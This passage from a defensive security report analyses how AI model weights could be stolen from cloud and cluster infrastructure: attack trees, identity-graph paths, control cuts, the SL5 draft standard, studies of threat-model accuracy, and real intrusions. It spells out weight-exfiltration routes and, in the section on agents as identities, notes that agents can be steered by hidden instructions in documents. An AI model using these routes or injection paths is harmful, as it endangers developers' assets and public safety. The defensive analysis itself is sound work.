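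AWS does limit how long the credentials last. When one role takes on another, as here, the second role's session lasts at most an hour. A thief who fetched the file in parts at 10 megabits a second would need 445 sessions over the 18.5 days, which would give the developer many chances to notice. At a gigabit a second, five sessions would be enough.

### Why a path to the bucket is not enough

The last step on that path requires two permissions. If a file is encrypted with a key from AWS's key service, whoever downloads it needs permission both to read the file and to decrypt with that key. If the requester has both, the storage service uses the key service to decrypt the file and sends a readable copy. If the requester can't use the key, AWS returns an error instead of the encrypted file.

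This rules out the shortcut in {C, E, T}, where the thief transfers the encrypted file while still working on the key service. With this form of encryption, the thief would have to defeat the key service first, so the theft would take 53.5 days instead of 35. The thief could still use the shortcut if the developer encrypted the file before uploading it.

An ordinary search for the shortest path to the bucket ignores the second permission. Suppose that the deployment role can read the file but cannot use the key, and that an audit role can use the key but cannot read the file. A thief who can reach both roles has a path to the bucket and a path to the key, but neither role can download the weights. Each request comes from one principal, so the right question is whether any single principal meets all three conditions:

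```
reach(start, p)  and  can_read(p, weight_file)  and  can_decrypt(p, key)
```

An analyst who checks only the shortest path can also miss a real one. If the shortest path ends at a role that can read the bucket but not use the key, the analyst may dismiss it and never look at a longer path to a role with both permissions. AWSHound's path search does not follow edges to keys, because using a key yields data and not a new identity. The edges are still in the graph, so the analyst can write a query that combines them with the edges for reading the bucket.

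BloodHound already handles a similar case in Active Directory. Taking control of a domain through an attack called DCSync requires two permissions to copy the domain's data, so BloodHound combines them into one edge that its search can follow. An analyst could define an edge called "can read the decrypted weights" in the same way.

The definition should also cover principals that can give themselves the missing permission. A role that can read the file and rewrite the key's policy is as dangerous as one that can already decrypt. An attacker can also combine two roles if one can grant the other use of the key. In the example, the theft would be possible if the audit role could issue such a grant to the deployment role.

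The combined query can miss paths to the decrypted weights in two cases. First, AWSHound does not draw an edge when a principal in one account can use a key in another. If the developer keeps its keys in a separate account, as a security team might well prefer, the query would find nobody who can read the decrypted weights, even if the deployment role can. Second, under AWS's default encryption, the storage service manages the keys, so permission to read the file is enough. A query that also requires permission to use a key would then miss every path.

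### Planning software and hypergraphs

Planning software can handle joint conditions directly because each action can require several facts. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2024), in *CloudLens*, built a planner called CloudExploit for AWS. It starts with a list of who holds which permissions and assumes that an attacker controls one user. Some actions pass a role's or group's permissions to a user, and others let the attacker add new permissions. The final action is an attack, which is possible only once the attacker holds everything the attack requires. Ransomware, for example, requires permission to write to a bucket and to create an encryption key.

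The team ran CloudExploit on the AWS configurations of 14 companies and found 507 users without administrator rights who could carry out at least one of six types of attack. Most of the plans had only two or three actions, so the users already had the permissions they needed or were close to getting them. In one company, many users could steal data that looked sensitive but was synthetic and meant for software development. The graph can't show which files are worth stealing, so someone at an AI developer has to mark the ones that contain weights.

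Finding these attacks is NP-hard, and the planner ran out of memory on the larger companies' data. The team therefore divided the data by AWS account, and sometimes into smaller groups. Dividing it this way would probably hide the path from the build system, because that path crosses accounts. On a public benchmark of 31 attacks, CloudExploit found 19. The other 12 involved services that the team had left out to keep the problem small.

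*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypergraph in which each edge can join a group of users, a type of resource and the policy that connects them. The time to build the hypergraph grows with the square of the system's size, but the time for each later query grows roughly with the square root. The paper reports a tenfold speed-up over a model based on the attributes of users and resources, with false positives at 6%, in tests with 200 to 4,000 users. Two of the four authors work for the company Zetafence.

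The method is fast because each query checks only whether a given user can perform a given operation on a given resource. Reading encrypted weights involves two operations on two resources, so it takes two queries and a check that the same principal can perform both operations. The paper's definition of a path also requires every edge to permit the same operation. The thief in the example edits a function, takes on a role and reads a file, so the thief's route would count as a path only under a broader definition.

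### Software and AI agents as identities

The packaging role belongs to a program, and no employee needs to log in as it. Identity graphs treat such service accounts like any other node, with an edge from each machine or function to the role it runs as. The graphs can also show new ways to reach a machine. For instance, an AWS management service lets a principal with the right permission run commands on a server. If the inference hosts use this service, that permission is enough for leaf H, running code on an inference host, even if the host has no known flaw.

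AI agents add another kind of identity. Kohler notes that they rarely act as the person who calls on them, and describes three ways in which this can open a path in Microsoft's cloud:

- An employee with few permissions uses an agent that acts with the credentials of whoever built it.
- An agent open to the public gives an anonymous visitor a way to act as a logged-in identity.
- An intruder takes over the template from which a company creates its agents, and may gain control of every agent based on it.

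SpecterOps offers a preview extension that maps these relationships, but has not published a test of how many of them it finds. For weight theft, the most important agents to map are those that can read a checkpoint or start a job that does. An agent that runs training experiments may need that access, and the graph then needs an edge to the agent from everyone who can give it instructions. The graph also needs an edge from anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, since an agent may follow instructions hidden in a document.

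Such an edge is less certain than one based on a policy. The agent may refuse the instruction, or its tools may only let it report a test score. An analyst can treat the edge as open until a test shows that the agent can't pass on the weights, because permissions don't enforce a refusal and the agent may not refuse every time.

### Links between platforms

A path can start outside the cloud that holds the weights. Developers often let GitHub, a service for storing and building code, log in to a cloud without a stored password. GitHub issues a short-lived token that identifies the repository, and the cloud exchanges it for a role. SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation* documents this login as an edge that can lead to AWS or Microsoft's cloud. In the example, anyone who can run a build job from the right repository could act as the build identity, so the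 analysis of the bucket should include the people who can change that repository.

Attack paths into the cloud can also start at office machines. *Detecting Azure Hybrid Machine Attack Paths with Graph Theory* (Woods, 2025) extends BloodHound's data to connect on-premises machines with their identities in Microsoft's cloud. A tool that covers each platform separately would show both parts of such a path but not the link between them.

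A partner's systems are harder to include in the developer's graph. The graph can show which of the developer's roles trust the partner's account, but not who inside the partner's company can use that account.

### Queries worth running

With millions of edges, the graph is too large to read, so an analyst has to ask it specific questions. These are useful for weights:

- Which principals can both read a weight file and use its key, or give themselves either permission?
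- Which users, machines, repositories and agents can reach one of those principals, and does each of them need to?
- Who can change the code of a function or server that runs under one of those roles?
- Which roles trust an outside company, or everyone in another account?
- Which machines are open to the internet and can also take on a role?
- Which buckets can anyone read without logging in?

Other tools offer ready-made versions of some of these. Cartography is an open-source project that records assets on more than 30 platforms in a graph. Its *Sample queries* includes one for buckets with anonymous access, and the security tool Prowler has examples that search the same graph for exposed machines and for machines that can take on roles. According to SpecterOps, which makes a competing tool, Cartography records relationships without working out whether the permissions have any effect. An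 analyst should therefore check its results against boundaries and organisation-wide caps.

Permissions change constantly, so even a correct result holds only for the day the data was collected. Before acting on a path, the analyst can test its edges with AWS's policy simulator, which checks one action by one principal in one account at a time. This is far too slow for searching a whole organisation but manageable for a path of four moves. The move between accounts needs a live test, where an authorised tester signs in as the packaging role and tries to take on the deployment role.

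## Choosing controls that cut every path

Once an analyst has listed the attacks, the developer needs a set of controls that blocks them all. The word "cut" can be confusing here, because the fault-tree term "minimal cut set" means a minimal attack by the thief, while a "cut" in a network graph is a set of edges the defender can remove to separate the thief from the goal. "Control cut" always refers to the defender's set.

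### From minimal attacks to control cuts

A control cut has to include at least one step from every minimal attack. Attack trees are coherent in Budde and Stoelinga's sense, meaning that adding a step never makes a successful attack fail. Every successful attack therefore contains a minimal one, so stopping the minimal attacks is enough to stop them all.

The example's five minimal attacks are {S, T}, {C, E, T}, {H, T}, {I, M} and {P}. Its control cuts follow from three observations:

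- Every cut includes P, because {P} has no other step to block.
- Every cut includes I or M.
- Every cut includes either T, which stops the other three attacks at once, or S, H and one of C and E.

That makes six minimal control cuts. With the blocking costs used for the spending front, they cost:

| Minimal control cut | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| {T, P, M} | 7 |
| {S, C, H, P, M} | 9 |
| {S, E, H, P, M} | 10 |
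| {T, P, I} | 11 |
| {S, C, H, P, I} | 13 |
| {S, E, H, P, I} | 14 |

For a larger tree, an analyst can change every AND gate to an OR gate and every OR gate to an AND gate, then apply the usual three rules for finding minimal attacks. The results are the control cuts, because the thief fails at an AND gate if any branch fails, but at an OR gate only if all branches fail.

Adding costs at OR gates and taking the minimum at AND gates also gives the cost of the cheapest cut, but only if no leaf has two parents. On the original tree, where T has two parents, this method gives $9 million instead of the correct $7 million. The cheapest way to close either the storage branch or the inference-host branch alone costs $3 million, while blocking T costs $4 million. The method therefore uses the $3 million option in each branch, for a total of $6 million, even though blocking T would close both for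 $4 million. In the earlier calculation, counting a shared leaf twice also made theft look harder than it was.

### The cheapest cut in a graph

If every edge in a graph is a move that a thief can make without meeting any other condition, the cheapest cut that blocks every path to the weights is quick to find. Each edge is like a pipe whose capacity is the cost of blocking it. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow from the thief's starting point to the weights equals the cost of the cheapest cut.

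Suppose that in the example's research cluster, patching the job service costs $30,000, deleting the saved login costs $10,000, and moving the weights folder so that the scheduler cannot read it costs $60,000. Let each $1,000 of cost be one unit of capacity. From the workstation, 30 units can flow to the scheduler through the flaw and 10 through the login, and all 40 can continue to the weights. Any cut has to stop that flow, so it must cost at least $40,000. Patching the service and deleting the login together cost exactly $40,000, so no cut is cheaper.

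The analyst gives infinite capacity to any edge the developer can't remove. If the maximum flow is then infinite, some path consists entirely of these edges, so the developer can't cut every path.

### When the problem becomes hard

This method fails in two situations that are common in real systems. The first is when a step needs several conditions at once, as when a thief needs permission both to read a file and to use its key. Removing either permission would be enough, but if the graph shows each as a separate route to the weights, the developer would pay to remove both. The second is when one control blocks many edges. New login keys for administrators might remove hundreds of edges for one price, but the flow method counts a separate cost for each edge.

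The problem is then to find the smallest or cheapest set that shares at least one element with every attack, which mathematicians call the minimum hitting set problem. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) proved that choosing the smallest set of security measures for an attack graph is equivalent to this problem.

A fast method for finding the smallest control cut in every attack tree is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. One can draw any collection of sets as an attack tree that has an OR gate over several AND gates, one for each set, with the set's elements as leaves. The control cuts of that tree are exactly the hitting sets of the collection.

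Analysts can settle for an approximate answer. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* includes a greedy algorithm with a proven bound on its error. Two years later, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing converted the task into set cover, another standard problem, and used textbook approximations to solve it.

The usual greedy rule is to keep buying the control that stops the most remaining attacks per dollar. In the example, the program starts with C and M, each of which stops one attack for $1 million. T, S and P then tie, at one attack for every $2 million. If the program picks T, it ends with {C, M, T, P} for $8 million, and a check for redundant controls then removes C, which lowers the cost to the minimum of $7 million. If it picks S, it ends with the $9 million cut. A textbook result limits the greedy cost to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* times the minimum,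 where *n* is the number of attacks. This limit is about 2.3 times the minimum for five attacks and 14 times for a million.

The analyst also has to decide whether to minimise the number of controls or their total cost. {T, P, I} and {T, P, M} both contain three controls, but one set costs $4 million more. In a generated graph, the analyst should choose only among facts that the developer can change directly. The developer can delete a saved login, but cannot directly delete "the thief runs code on the scheduler", because that fact follows from others in the graph.

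### Permissions that have to stay

A cut that removes few edges may still include a permission that the business relies on. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) looks for ways to cut a graph when nobody knows in advance which edges the IT team can give up. One of its graphs, from a real organisation, had 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 edges. Removing eight of those edges would have separated the lowest tier of accounts and machines from the most powerful one.

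Ngo's program shows an administrator one attack path at a time, and the administrator picks an edge on that path to remove. This continues until no path is left or the program reaches a limit. Ngo simulated the administrator's choices at random, with a higher probability for edges that seemed safer to remove. On the real graph, with a limit of 30 paths, the six versions of the program needed an average of 18.5 to 18.8 choices, more than twice the minimum of eight. An administrator who removes the least disruptive edge on each path will often choose one outside the smallest cut.

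Ngo also compared the program with an earlier method that asks for a yes or no on one edge at a time. On three artificial networks of 10,070 nodes, with at most ten questions, Ngo's program completed the cut in 459 to 504 of 512 trials, and the earlier method in 96 to 144. Part of this difference arises because an administrator who answers yes or no can refuse every edge on a path, whereas Ngo's program always requires a choice. If every edge on a path is essential, a real administrator would have no acceptable choice.

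A second program in the thesis lets the administrator refuse to remove an edge. It stops when it has found either a complete cut or a complete path that the administrator insists on keeping. It also generalises from each answer. If the administrator agrees to remove an edge with certain risky features, such as full control over another account, the program assumes the same answer for any other edge that has all of those features, even if it has others too. On the same organisation's data, with a single starting point and a single target, the best version needed about 4.5 questions on average, again with simulated answers.

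A cluster can't train a model if none of its machines can read the checkpoints, so some edges to the weights must remain. Finding the paths that can't be cut is useful. Ngo proposes placing decoys on them to maximise the time between the intruder's first contact with a decoy and the takeover of the target.

### Cutting every attack twice

All these methods assume that controls never fail. Suppose instead that each control has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all three controls in {T, P, M} hold is 0.9³, or about 73%, so there is about a 27% chance that at least one attack is open.

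A stricter requirement is that every minimal attack should meet at least two independent controls. The developer can do this in two ways:

- **Double the cheapest cut.** It buys two controls each for T, P and M. If the second costs as much as the first, the total is $14 million.
- **Spread the controls over different steps.** It blocks S, C, H, T, I and M once each. P still needs two controls because it is the only step in its attack. The total is $20 million.

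If all failures are independent, the cheaper first plan leaves a 3% chance that some attack is open, compared with 4.6% for the second. But two controls on the same step are more likely to fail together. If a single cause has a 5% chance of defeating both controls on a step, that chance rises to 17% for the first plan and 9% for the second.

An analyst can look for such causes by asking, for each pair of controls, whether one act by the thief would disable both. Two cut-offs for large transfers count as only one control if a thief with a stolen administrator session can turn both off. RAND calls for two to eight independent layers at its higher security levels, and layers must pass the same test to count as independent.

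The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies the idea to links between buildings. It requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each link, so that a flaw in one supplier's hardware, firmware or key handling would not expose the traffic. Using different suppliers doesn't make the devices fully independent, because the same employee may configure both and both may use the same encryption algorithm. The standard also quotes NIST's warning that more varied equipment adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

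### Do cuts close to the weights stop unlisted attacks?

With the cheapest cut in the research cluster, one new flaw in the job service would reopen the path. Moving the weights folder costs $20,000 more, but it closes that path no matter how the thief takes over the scheduler.

The general argument is that a network has far more ways in than ways for the weights to leave. A control on the last necessary step works whatever the earlier steps were, even if the thief got in by a route nobody thought of, which a control at the entrance would miss. If this is right, the $7 million cut, which blocks the transfer, should stop more unlisted thefts than the $9 million cut, which blocks ways in.

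Several thefts that the example tree omits can serve as a test:

| Theft with no branch in the tree | {T, P, M}, $7 million | {S, C, H, P, M}, $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| The build system's identity reaches the storage bucket | Stopped, if the bucket accepts requests only from the developer's network | Not stopped |
| An intruder takes over the job scheduler and sends the weights out | Stopped, if the cluster uses the monitored exit | Not stopped |
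| An employee takes a drive out of a cluster machine | Stopped by the searches at the door | Stopped by the searches at the door |
| A misconfigured bucket gives anyone a decrypted copy | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| A thief steals a laptop that holds a forgotten copy | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Only the cheaper cut stops the first two thefts. Both cuts stop the third because both include M. The last two get past T because the data never crosses the monitored exit. Cuts close to the weights therefore protect against unlisted ways in, but not against unlisted copies or ways out.

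The tradeoff still favors the defender, because a developer might be able to list every copy and every exit but cannot list every flaw that someone may find next year. The approach suits weights better than training methods, which, as RAND points out, can leak to someone who only sees a screen.

### The SL5 draft standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes this approach further than most companies would currently accept. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, published version 0.1 in March 2026. This version mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap and working prototypes among the planned results. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one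 of the standard's authors, the team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies.

Under the draft, a company's most sensitive models stay on a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain every system that works directly on the weights. Four of the draft's controls would affect the example as follows:

| Control | What it cuts in the example | Cost to research |
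|---|---|---|
| Weight enclaves | C and P, because neither the cloud bucket nor an ordinary partner's machines could hold a copy | Training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings move into the enclaves |
| Physical limit on outbound bandwidth | T, for every copy in an enclave | Larger transfers have to go by encrypted drive |
| Dual authorisation | I, and S where one session is enough to decrypt the weights | A second person has to approve each sensitive operation |
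| Only approved, signed code | H, for code that nobody approved | No interactive coding in an enclave |

The enclave's ban on outside connections also rules out serving customers from its network. The draft's main use case is a company whose AI systems do most of its research, so that using the model internally is worth more than selling access. The example developer sells access to its best model, so it would have to stop or keep a customer-facing copy outside the standard's protection, where {H, T} would remain possible.

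The hardware limit on bandwidth works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where it isn't. To stay under the limit, a company could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. It could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside carry it out. The draft leaves the limit itself an open question.

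Each enclave has to be in a single building, and enclaves can't connect directly to one another over a network. According to the draft, these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One speculative workaround in the draft is to have couriers carry each day's updates between sites on encrypted drives.

Those drives would also create a new attack. Searches at the door block M because guards can stop every drive, but they would have to let authorised drives through. A thief could steal one in transit and obtain its key separately. The tree therefore needs another branch, an AND gate over those two steps, and the developer needs a control on at least one of them.

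**Dual authorisation** requires two people to approve any operation that the company designates as sensitive, especially one on weights or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

In the example, a thief might then have to recruit two insiders. The cost of {I, M} would rise from $1 million to $1.9 million, more than an OC3 team can spend. Its probability would fall from 0.14 to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028, assuming the two recruitments are independent. If the first insider could point to a willing colleague, raising the chance of the second recruitment to 0.5, the probability would be 0.07. The draft presents dual authorisation partly as a way to compensate for the limits of private vetting, and leaves open whether a company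 can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

**Approved code.** An enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and signed. This works against intruders whether they arrive by a known or an unknown route. It also slows researchers who study the model's internal workings, because they need the weights and can no longer change a few lines of code and immediately run them again. To limit the slowdown, the draft proposes letting AI systems run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, where code doesn't need a full human review.

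Approving programs individually leaves a gap similar to the problem with RAND's list of separate attack vectors. An intruder may be able to steal the weights by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. The draft suggests that the chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that companies could merge operations into larger units and test each unit as a whole.

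The draft also calls for chips that prevent the host computer from reading their memory, so that running code on an inference host would no longer expose the weights. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's own processor, and commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attacks. Because such features take years to develop, the draft says companies should start working with chip makers while still planning their systems.

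## Controlled tests of what threat models miss

A control cut stops every attack in the model, so its value depends on how many attacks the model leaves out. Researchers have tested threat models by asking three different questions:

- Did analysts find the threats that experts already knew?
- Did the paths that a program predicted match the ones attackers used?
- Did the model lead anyone to a better decision?

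A team that finds every threat on an expert's list could still miss the path an intruder takes, because the expert may have missed it too.

### Students with a checklist

Some of the clearest figures on missed threats come from a test of STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst diagrams how data moves through a system, notes which types of threat apply to each part of the diagram, and then looks for specific threats in a published catalogue of 12 threat trees, using their leaves as a checklist.

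In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years. The students worked in teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, two of the researchers decided which leaves of the catalogue applied and marked each team's report against them. Precision is the share of a team's reported threats that were correct, and recall is the share of the applicable threats the team found.

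| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students (teams) | 41 (10) | 16 (4) |
| Security controls already in the system | None | Logins and access rules |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Average recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The teams made few false claims but missed about two-thirds of the threats. In the first two years, one team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, another found 8 of 60, and a typical team found about a quarter.

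The number of correct threats a team found had no clear link to the hours it worked. In the first two years, the students typically rated each step as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them. An analyst's confidence in a finished tree is therefore weak evidence that the tree is complete.

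In the two categories with the most missed threats, Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept missing. If misses are roughly random, combining several teams' lists should help a great deal. If each team had an independent 36% chance of finding any given threat, three teams together would find 74% of the threats, and five would find 89%. Teams with the same training would probably find more of the same threats, so combining their lists would help less, but the result still supports Schneier's advice to pass an attack tree to someone else.

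The study can't show whether the students would have thought of a new attack. They already had the catalogue, so recall measured how thoroughly they applied it. The marking also counted a threat as correct only if it matched a leaf in the catalogue, so any real attack missing from the catalogue would have counted as a mistake.

### Attack trees compared with other methods

Other experiments compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each of a system's functions. Scandariato and colleagues summarise one by Opdahl and Sindre (2009), in which 63 students tended to find more threats with attack trees. Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct or relevant, so some of the extra threats may have been mistakes.

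*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* describes a similar experiment with practitioners at their workplace. Attack trees again tended to help people find more threats, but misuse cases drew more attention to threats related to earlier stages of development. An analyst who used only trees might therefore miss some of those.

Counting threats also treats them as equally important. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study comparing a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats. Those who left it until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. For model weights, finding one forgotten copy can matter more than finding five more ways into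 a storage bucket that the tree already covers.

Several newer experiments don't measure missed threats at all:

- *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) measured precision and productivity but not recall.
- *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) is a plan for an experiment on whether diagrams or a language model's advice help people judge if a proposed threat is real.
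- Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability*, had 38 bachelor's students with little technical background draw attack-defence trees, attack graphs and diagrams in a third notation, CORAS. They found no significant difference in how acceptable the three were.

The students in the 2025 experiment worked from news articles about cyberattacks. They showed that beginners can draw an attack someone has already described. That skill is useful if managers are to take part in the analysis, but it is different from finding an attack nobody has reported.

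### Why an expert's answer key is not enough

Recall is measured against a list of threats that is treated as complete. In these experiments an expert writes the list, so it can contain only attacks that experts already know or can work out. A path that nobody has thought of isn't on the list, so students' recall doesn't fall when they miss it.

Experts can miss threats even in a classroom exercise. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* gave the same case to security experts and graduate students, who used diagrams that connect an unwanted event to its causes and consequences. The students identified most of the experts' threats and others that the experts had not listed. Those additional threats might have counted as errors if the students had been graded against the experts' list.

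The same problem arises when software builds the threat model. *Empirical evaluation of a threat modeling language as a cybersecurity assessment tool* (Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues, 2024) tested coreLang, a language for describing computer systems so that software can generate attack graphs and simulate attacks. The study compared the simulations with assessments by security experts and penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Schiele and Gadyatskaya summarise the result as favouring the computer-generated graphs. But if the software and the experts overlook the same attack path, the comparison counts their agreement as a success.

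If a test used RAND's 38 attack vectors as its answer key for weight theft, a tree that included all 38 would have perfect recall but could still miss an unpublished method or a combination of vectors that leads to the weights.

### Predicted paths and real attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested the tool MulVAL using attackers rather than a prepared list of correct answers. They built networks for eight invented organisations, with 199 target machines. They scanned the machines for known flaws and gave MulVAL the results, along with the firewall settings and other network details. MulVAL then predicted which machines an attacker on the internet could fully control.

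Two teams of security specialists from Sweden's defence research agency and armed forces attacked the networks for 48 hours in November 2012, looking for hidden secret keys. They used only publicly available tools and known exploits. They took full control of 40 machines:

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines taken over | Machines not taken over | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
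| Full control impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

MulVAL had predicted only 6 of the 40 successful takeovers (15%). It had marked 80 machines as open to full control, and 80 machines chosen at random would on average have included 16 of the 40 that were taken over.

The scanner was part of the cause, because it had missed the flaws that the attackers used on all 34 unpredicted machines. One unreported Windows flaw let them into 24 machines. An AI developer with thousands of identical inference hosts could have the same problem on a larger scale, because one missing entry would make the graph wrong about every host.

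When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only seven more takeovers, so better scanning alone would not have been enough. On the other 27 machines, it predicted that the attacker could run code but not gain full control, because it modeled an attack over the network as giving only an ordinary user's rights. After the researchers corrected that assumption too, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers according to one passage of the paper and 39 according to another.

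They could make those corrections because they knew what the attackers had done, which an analyst working in advance would not know. A more cautious approach is to treat any ability to run code as a takeover. With the missing flaws added, this approach also covers all 40 machines, but it marks the vast majority of the others as open, so it does little to help the defender decide what to fix first.

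The mistake about user rights could hide a way to steal the weights. In the example's research cluster, a thief needs administrator rights on the job scheduler to read the shared weights folder. If the program treated the flaw in the job service as giving only ordinary rights, it would miss the route through that flaw. The graph would still show the route through the saved login, but once the developer deleted that login, the graph would wrongly show no path to the weights.

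The evidence is stronger for missed attacks than for false alarms. A successful takeover proves that an attack was possible, but attackers may fail only because they ran out of time or ideas. MulVAL marked 74 machines that the attackers never took over, but they might have taken some of them in a longer exercise.

The networks were also unusual, since some machines had gone without updates for a decade and the simulated staff opened every attachment and clicked every link. Sommestad and Sandström expected similar attack graph programs to have the same weaknesses, but they tested only one program with one scanner. Their attackers had no unpublished exploits, so a state with such exploits could have taken over machines that even a corrected graph would show as safe. The comparison also covered only control of machines, not whether an attacker could then move a very large file out unnoticed.

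### Did the model improve decisions?

An incomplete threat model may still be useful if it leads people to fix something they would otherwise have ignored. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York*, studied this at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city government's computer systems. Twenty-five of its staff learned a method called Center of Gravity in 2017. Like an attack tree, the method works downwards, from the asset on which everything else depends to what that asset needs, how each need could fail, and who could cause the failure.

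The staff had an hour of group training, and then each spent an hour applying the method to their own job. Together they proposed 147 different measures, 64% of which were new to the organisation. The organisation started carrying out some of their plans within a week, and 20 of the 25 staff were still using the method regularly a month later. Over 120 days, the new measures blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented intruders from taking over five privileged accounts, and fixed three flaws in public web servers.

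This shows that a short modelling exercise can change what an organisation does, with measurable benefits. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this method. An hour spent thinking about security in any organised way might have led to many of the same measures. Stevens and colleagues also didn't measure which threats the staff missed, or how many of the 541 attempts would have failed anyway.

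The STRIDE study offers weaker evidence from its third year, when four teams wrote requirements for logins and access rules before their analysis and revisited them afterwards. At first, the teams assumed that some form of login existed. After the analysis, they asked for hard-to-guess credentials, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. Some teams also wanted to encrypt stored data in case an insider got around the access rules. No comparison group revised its requirements without using STRIDE, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of a second attempt.

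### Testing a model of weight theft

None of these experiments tested a model of an AI developer's infrastructure. Most used students and small or invented systems, and the New York study involved a city government's ordinary networks. We therefore can't conclude that a tree for weight theft misses 64% of the attacks, or that a graph of a training cluster predicts only 15% of takeovers. But the experiments show that people can make large omissions even when they follow a method carefully.

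A developer could adapt the Swedish test to its own systems. It would first save a dated copy of its attack tree and graph, so that nobody could add a missing path after seeing the attack. A red team that had seen neither would then try to steal a dummy file as large as the weights, which would also test the transfer that the Swedish exercise left out. The developer would compare each step the team took with the saved copy.

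One theft by a path outside the model would prove the model incomplete, but it takes many thefts along predicted paths to support the claim that it is complete. If five independent thefts all followed paths in the model, up to 45% of successful thefts could still follow other paths, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 independent thefts, all along paths in the model.

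## Real intrusions compared with the models

No AI developer has published a dated tree or graph that anyone could set beside a later theft. The comparison therefore has to start from documented intrusions and ask which of their steps a competent team could have drawn beforehand. Where the team would have failed, the miss is one of four kinds:

| Kind of miss | What went wrong | How it could happen in the example |
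|---|---|---|
| Unknown step | Nobody on the team knew the step was possible | A thief reads the weights through a physical signal that nobody has studied |
| Missed connection | The team knew the steps but not that one led to the next | The build system's identity can reach the storage bucket |
| Misjudged cost | The team drew the path but thought it too expensive for any thief | The partner's copy costs far less to take than its label suggests |
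| Outside the boundary | The path ran through people or systems that the team had left out | The tree stops at the developer's own network and omits the partner |

One intrusion can include several misses, so it makes more sense to sort the steps than the intrusions.

### A consumer key that opened business email

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, published the fullest public account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

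When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Microsoft had separate keys for consumer and business accounts. The group obtained a consumer key from 2016 and signed its own tokens with it, and the business mail service accepted them.

A team could have foreseen the theft of a key. Investigators link the same group to the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA, which let the attackers generate other people's login codes. The missed connection was between a consumer key and business email. Customers had asked for a single place to look up valid keys, so Microsoft published both kinds together, but it did not adequately update the software meant to tell them apart. An attack tree for business email would probably have included the theft of a business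 key but left consumer keys to another team's tree.

The key should also have been invalid by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. The company replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys.

This affects leaf S in the example, "steal an administrator session". A thief with a signing key makes a session instead of stealing one. The $2 million defence against S, login keys that a thief cannot copy, would not help because the thief never logs in. The $9 million control cut relies on blocking S, so it would leave this theft open. The $7 million cut would still stop the file at the monitored exit.

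### Other connections that nobody drew

Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, entered Microsoft's corporate systems in late 2023. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that the group had guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login factor. From that account, the group took over an old test application that still had extensive permissions in the corporate environment, and used those permissions to get into staff mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which did not investigate this case, notes that the intruders also reached source code and internal systems.

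Password guessing and the abuse of application permissions were both familiar techniques. An identity graph could have shown the whole path, because the permissions were on record, but only if it included data from the test environment. Leaving that environment out because it held nothing valuable would have been a mistake.

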